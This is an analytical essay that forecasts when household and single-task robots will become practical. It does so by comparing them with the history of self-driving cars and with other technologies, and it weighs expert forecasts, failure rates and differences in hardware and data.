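Grippers should show wear much sooner in commercial work than in household work. DYNA folded 200,000 towels in three months, which required 800,000 grasps if each towel takes four. A family that folds 30 items a day would need about 18 years to fold that many. Even if three robots shared DYNA's work, each gripper did about six years of household folding. Kitchens, however, also expose grippers to water, grease and heat, which they rarely encounter in a towel-folding room.

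Wear can also make a trained policy less reliable. If a joint loosens, the same command puts the gripper in a slightly different place, and a robot that learned on new arms starts to miss. Skild AI has demonstrated a model that adapts when motors jam or limbs break, according to Rivière and Denain, so training on damaged robots may help. Carmakers can use data from millions of older vehicles to estimate how a part will age, but no maker of household robots has such a record yet.

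## What the driving record predicts for robots

Google's engineers finished the last of their ten routes in mid-2010. If that was the convincing demonstration for self-driving cars, the wait was five to sixteen years, depending on which later result a forecaster treats as the endpoint.

| Result | Date | Years after mid-2010 |
|---|---|---|
| One driverless ride on public roads | October 2015 | 5.3 |
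| Driverless rides for the public in one suburb | October 2020 | 10.3 |
| The same in five cities | August 2025 | 15.1 |
| About 500,000 rides a week | Spring 2026 | About 16 |

In the 2015 ride, a Google prototype carried Steve Mahan in Austin with no driver, according to *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*. Because it was a single trip, it is better treated as a second demonstration than as an end point. The last row relies on a podcast page, Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, which reports that the service provides nearly 500,000 rides a week in 10 cities.

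Waymo was growing so fast that the exact ride threshold has little effect on the end point. Google's *AI in the physical world powering the future of driving* reports more than 250,000 rides a week in 2025, so halving the threshold moves the end point by only about a year. Choosing between service in a suburb and a large service as the end point moves it by more than five years.

### Where to start the clock for robots

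One natural starting date is April 2025, when Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 cleaning homes that were not in its training data. Another comes from Patel, who asked Levine whether the "cool demo" might still be five years away, with another ten years to wait after that. The table adds the driving delays to both dates.

| Robot equivalent | If the clock started in April 2025 | If it starts in mid-2030 |
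|---|---|---|
| One unsupervised trial in an ordinary home (5.3 years) | Mid-2030 | Late 2035 |
| A household robot that anyone in one district can buy (10.3 years) | Mid-2035 | Late 2040 |
| A large service in many cities (about 16 years) | 2041 | 2046 |

April 2025 is probably too early a date for the robotics equivalent of Google's ten routes. Each route required at least two hours of driving without any help. π0.5 often needed several attempts at a chore, and a year later π0.7 still needed a person to talk it through cooking a sweet potato. A fair equivalent would be an afternoon's housework in each of ten unfamiliar homes without anyone intervening.

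In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown even a laboratory robot that could get around almost any American home. He pointed out that the "homes" in the videos have wide, clear walkways and no people in them. This slightly understates what π0.5 achieved, since it worked in three real homes, but it used wheeled robots and Brooks's test includes steps.

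π0.5 may be a better match for Stanley, which won the desert race in October 2005, fifteen years before the Chandler service opened. Fifteen years from April 2025 is 2040, almost the same answer as starting the shorter delay in 2030.

Karpathy rejected both the start and end points of this measurement when he spoke to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*. He starts from Carnegie Mellon's 1986 van, and he considers self-driving unfinished until it reaches a scale where people no longer need a licence. By that definition the delay is already forty years, and the driving record gives only a minimum for its full length.

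Anyone who picks an earlier start date for cars should do the same for robots, though. In 1973 a robot at the University of Edinburgh called Freddy II assembled a toy car from a heap of loose parts. Adding the 34 years between the 1986 van and the Chandler service gives useful household robots in about 2007, which was clearly wrong. Karpathy's point about the end date is harder to answer. Half a million rides a week is a tiny share of American travel, and he told Patel that Waymo's service wasn't yet economical.

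### Adjusting for the differences

The earlier cases give seven reasons robots might take more or less time than cars. Most of these reasons apply differently to a robot that does one paid task than to one that runs a household.

| Difference | One paid task | Running a household | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of failure | Much sooner | Sooner for towels and toys, little change for hot liquids or work near children | Strong in warehouses, where Amazon uses robots that often fail; weak in homes |
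| Starting technology | Sooner | Sooner, by four years at most | Moderate: better networks sped up Waymo and Tesla but left years of work |
| Breadth of tasks | Little effect | Later, possibly by many years | Moderate: π0.7 combines skills on short new tasks and struggles on long ones |
| Data | Slightly later | Later | Moderate: robot makers have no customer fleet, but Waymo didn't either |
| Hardware | Slightly later | Later | Moderate: simple grippers do more than expected, but complex hands wear out |
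| Permission | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner, unless liability replaces permits as a brake | Strong that permits caused little of the delay for cars |
| Remote help | Sooner | A paid service sooner, but not an autonomous one | Strong for service dates, weak for how fast it improves the robot |

The four-year limit on how much time starting technology could save comes from the time Waymo took after image-recognition networks improved in about 2013. The actual saving may be smaller. *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* reports that Dolgov said in 2018 that deep networks had cut Waymo's errors in detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months. That added two nines to the reliability of one part of the system, but the company still needed at least two more years to open to the public.

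According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), pretrained models that combine images and language reason well about unusual scenes but are too slow to control a car and have a weak sense of space. Waymo uses them to give hints to a faster system. Slowness should be less of a problem for a robot that can pause while working at a sink, but a weak sense of space is just as much of a problem when the robot reaches for a glass.

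Waymo also argues that a company can't reach full autonomy by steadily improving driver assistance, because a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. If the same is true of housework, a robot will reveal fewer problems in thousands of hours of supervised or teleoperated chores than in the same number of hours working alone in customers' homes. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this argument favours a company with a long head start. Physical Intelligence has no such head start, but its researchers similarly stress that deployment exposes limits that benchmarks miss, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

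Hardware is the one area where the delay could shrink without much effort from robot makers. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) lists parts that other industries have already made cheap. He credits smartphones with cheap cameras and motion sensors, electric scooters with cheap, strong motors and batteries, and smart appliances with $3 processors. But no mass-market product needs a mechanical hand, so robot companies have to pay for better hands themselves.

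### Dolgov's four gaps

In a 2026 talk for the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Seven Lessons from Building Physical AI*, Dolgov described four gaps between AI that acts in the physical world and AI that works only on a computer. Summify's *The Demo Is Only 1% Of The Work* summarises them as delay, data, validation and the consequences of error. Dolgov drew them from cars, so they can be used to check the adjustments. The wait for a robot that faces all four gaps should be more like the wait for self-driving cars.

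A laundry robot that folds towels shares only one serious problem with self-driving cars, a lack of training data. The internet holds no stock of recorded forces and joint movements, just as it held no stock of driving decisions. A mistake wastes only a few seconds. Delay is rarely a problem because the towel stays put while the robot computes its next move. Validation is also easy, since a worker can see whether a towel is folded and the robot can fold thousands in a week.

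A household robot has all four problems in at least some of its work. Its worst errors can injure people. Unlike a car in traffic, it can often slow down to allow for delay, but it must react quickly to a slipping glass or a child's hand. Validation may be the hardest of the four, because nobody can list everything a robot will encounter in a stranger's home over six months.

Towels therefore have less in common with cars than the word "robot" suggests, and running a household has more.

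### Other classes a forecaster could choose

The driving record is popular partly because it is recent and vivid. Other technologies are arguably just as similar to robots, and their delays were very different.

| Technology | Start | First paid or public use | Years | Main difference from a household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-1, June 2018 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4.4 | Copies cost almost nothing |
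| Robot vacuums | Electrolux prototype on television, 1996 | 2001 | 5 | They hardly handle objects |
| Industrial arms | Patent application, 1954 | General Motors, 1961 | 7 | Engineers arrange the workplace around them |
| Driverless taxis | Ten routes, mid-2010 | Chandler, October 2020 | 10.3 | They do a single task |
| Towel-folding robots | Berkeley, 2010 | DYNA, about 2025 | About 15 | They do a single, fairly safe task |

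Adding these delays to April 2025 gives dates from late 2029 to 2040. The shortest delay comes from language models, the reference class that robot companies prefer. Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's team calls its current stage the "GPT-1 moment" for robotics. If robots reached that stage in April 2026 and then progressed as fast as language models did, the robotics equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive in September 2030.

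That is close to Levine's median for the household robot, and he uses the same comparison. He told Patel that coding assistants began by finishing single functions and took on larger tasks as people came to trust them. He expects robots to progress in a similar way, from making coffee to running a coffee shop.

The starting point for this comparison is uncertain, as it is for driving. Brooks dates modern neural networks from 1960 and says language models were sixty years in the making. Dolgov's gaps also weaken the comparison, because they are differences between physical machines and this kind of software. Karpathy thinks the lessons of driving apply to a good deal of software, but he still told Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". OpenAI could serve new users by renting more computers, while a robot company has to build each customer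 a machine and repair it when it breaks.

Industrial arms show that early sales of a robot may be weak evidence that it will soon work in many settings. Factories now use more than four million arms, but after 65 years nearly all of them still work in spaces that engineers arranged for them. A forecaster in 1961 could have correctly predicted that arms would soon be useful and still been several decades off about when they would work in kitchens.

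The towel row is the most troubling for optimists because it comes from robotics. In 2010, a general-purpose robot called PR2 at Berkeley folded previously unseen towels in 50 out of 50 attempts, taking about 25 minutes per towel. DYNA's robot later folded napkins in under two minutes each, and paying customers used its system for towels. The learning methods behind this speed did not exist for most of the fifteen years in between, so the delay may reflect conditions in 2010 more than those in 2025. But people who watched PR2 succeed every time could not have guessed that speed would delay practical use for so long.

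### Companies and technologies that failed

Every row in that table ends in success, which makes the delays look shorter than they should. Kahneman's curriculum teams, 40% of which never finished, show how much this can matter. The median for those that did finish was about eight and a half years if they were spread evenly. But half of all the teams had finished only when five-sixths of the eventual finishers had, after about nine and a half years. In general, if a share q of projects never succeeds, the median for all of them falls at this point among the successes:

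position = 0.5 ÷ (1 − q)

If more than half fail, the median project never finishes. The correction also grows when delays vary more than the curriculum teams' did. Suppose about two-thirds of the delays in a class of technologies fall between half and twice the median. If a quarter of those technologies never arrive, the median wait rises by about a third, and if 40% never arrive, it nearly doubles.

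A large share of the companies developing self-driving cars gave up, including Uber, Argo and Cruise. Such failures are a reason to doubt a particular robotics company's launch date, but they matter little for predicting when any household robot will go on sale, because that takes only one surviving company.

Robotics companies have also failed after selling many robots. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots called Baxter and Sawyer to factories between 2012 and 2018. The robots had arms and a screen for a face, and factories could move them from job to job. Rethink closed in 2018, although one Sawyer kept working in Oregon until late 2025 and logged more than 35,000 hours. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 even though it had put 55 million cleaning robots into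 homes. Brooks expects most of today's humanoid companies to disappear too, and the survivors to redefine the product as something easier to build.

Whole technologies can also be missing from the list of precedents. Brooks notes that the companies formed to build the Hyperloop, a train in a near-vacuum tube, have all shut down. Nobody uses the Hyperloop as a precedent for robots, because people look for precedents among things that eventually worked. Self-driving cars might have been left out too if someone had compiled the list in late 2022, just after Argo closed.

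### Forecasts with dates on them

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2016 | A machine folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 |
| Musk, April 2024 | Tesla may sell its Optimus humanoid to other companies | End of 2025 |
| Musk, January 2026 | Tesla sells Optimus to the public | End of 2027 |
| Levine, 2025 | A robot runs a household | 2030 (median) |
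| A humanoid company's chief executive, cited by Brooks | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A robot that can get around almost any US home goes on sale | No earlier than 2030, or 2035 at an affordable price |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |
| Brooks, 2025 | Robots in real use are still far less dexterous than people | Beyond 2036 |

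The survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, shows that experts with no product to sell can also forecast dates that are too early. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots folded simple clothes at about a fifth of human speed, more than three years after the surveyed researchers' median forecast.

Musk's forecasts for Optimus resemble his forecasts for cars. In April 2024 he predicted that Tesla would start selling the robot in about 20 months, and by January 2026 he had moved the date back by two years. Even if Tesla meets the new date, the wait will have been about 120% longer than he first forecast. He did describe the 2024 dates as guesses. Tesla could also sell a humanoid long before it can do much housework, as 1X did with NEO, so a sale would be weak evidence of when a robot can run a home.

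The forecast that 10% of households, or about 13 million homes, will have robots by the end of 2030 requires implausibly fast growth. If humanoid makers had 10,000 robots in homes at the end of 2026, a figure chosen for illustration, the number would have to grow sixfold every year. Waymo roughly tripled its mileage in 2025, and at that rate the robots would reach 13 million homes in mid-2033. Brooks gives a slower example, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for complex technology. At that rate, the robots would take 22 years to reach 13 million homes.

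Levine's date is the most useful, because he says what the robot has to do and gives a median. The driving record allows two corrections to it. Driverless cars took 30% to 155% longer than four early forecasts predicted, if arrival means service in five cities. If Levine's five years are too short by the same proportion, the household robot will arrive between early 2032 and mid-2038. The second correction uses Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which starts at the class average and moves a fraction r of the way towards the expert's date. It gives 2034 if the class average is mid-2035 and r is 0.3. Nobody has measured r for robotics forecasts, but its value makes little difference here because Levine's date and the class average are only five years apart.

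Only some of Brooks's forecasts contradict Levine's. A robot that met Levine's description in 2030 could still have clumsy hands, provided that two fingers were enough for the housework. But it would almost certainly need to get around a cluttered home, and Brooks thinks robots that can do so may not be on sale even by the dates he gives. His record suggests some caution about that forecast, since his forecast for taxis in San Francisco was eight years too late.

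### The first chore and the last

A company that needs a robot for only one paid task can choose whichever job turns out to be easiest to automate, but a household robot isn't ready until it can do the hardest chore its owner considers essential. The second robot can arrive decades after the first, even if the average chore takes equally long to automate in both cases.

Suppose a home needs 20 chores done, and robots take ten years to become reliable at a typical one. Assume that the delays vary as before, with about two-thirds of them between five and twenty years, and that progress on each chore is independent of progress on the others. Robots would then be ready to do the first chore after about 3 years and the last after about 35. A robot that can do any 15 of the 20 would arrive after about 15 years, so the timeline depends heavily on whether customers will accept a robot that can't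 do every chore.

If one model learns all the chores together, the dates will be close to each other, and the first and last could both fall near ten years. Much of the disagreement between Levine and the sceptics is about whether this will happen, and the evidence from π0.7 and from paid laundry work doesn't settle it.

For a single paid task, the prediction from the driving record was too late. Ten years from April 2025 is 2035, but DYNA's robots were folding towels for customers by early 2026, although the company hasn't said how often people stepped in. Levine's hope of a useful robot within a year or two looks reasonable. Each new job needs its own estimate, based mainly on how serious a failure would be and how uniform the objects are.

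A sensible starting point for the household robot is the time self-driving cars took to get from a demonstration to a service in one district. Counted from April 2025, that gives mid-2035. Subtracting three or four years for better starting technology gives about 2032. The breadth of household tasks, the need for data and the difficulty of building hands all lengthen the wait by an unknown amount. If together they double the shortened wait, the date becomes 2038 to 2040, which also fits the view that the real demonstration hasn't happened yet. The late 2030s therefore seem the best single estimate, though the doubling is a guess.

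The range around it has to be wide, because cars are one case. If cars and robots really were two draws from the same class, there would be an even chance that robots take longer than cars did, whatever the adjustments. With delays that vary by a factor of two, an 80% range stretches the estimate in both directions by

e^(1.28 × √2 × ln 2) ≈ 3.5

The 1.28 makes this an 80% range, and the √2 is included because both cars and robots may be unusually fast or slow for their class. Dividing and multiplying a wait of about 13 years by 3.5 gives a range from 2029 to the early 2070s. This doesn't account for the chance that household robots never arrive.
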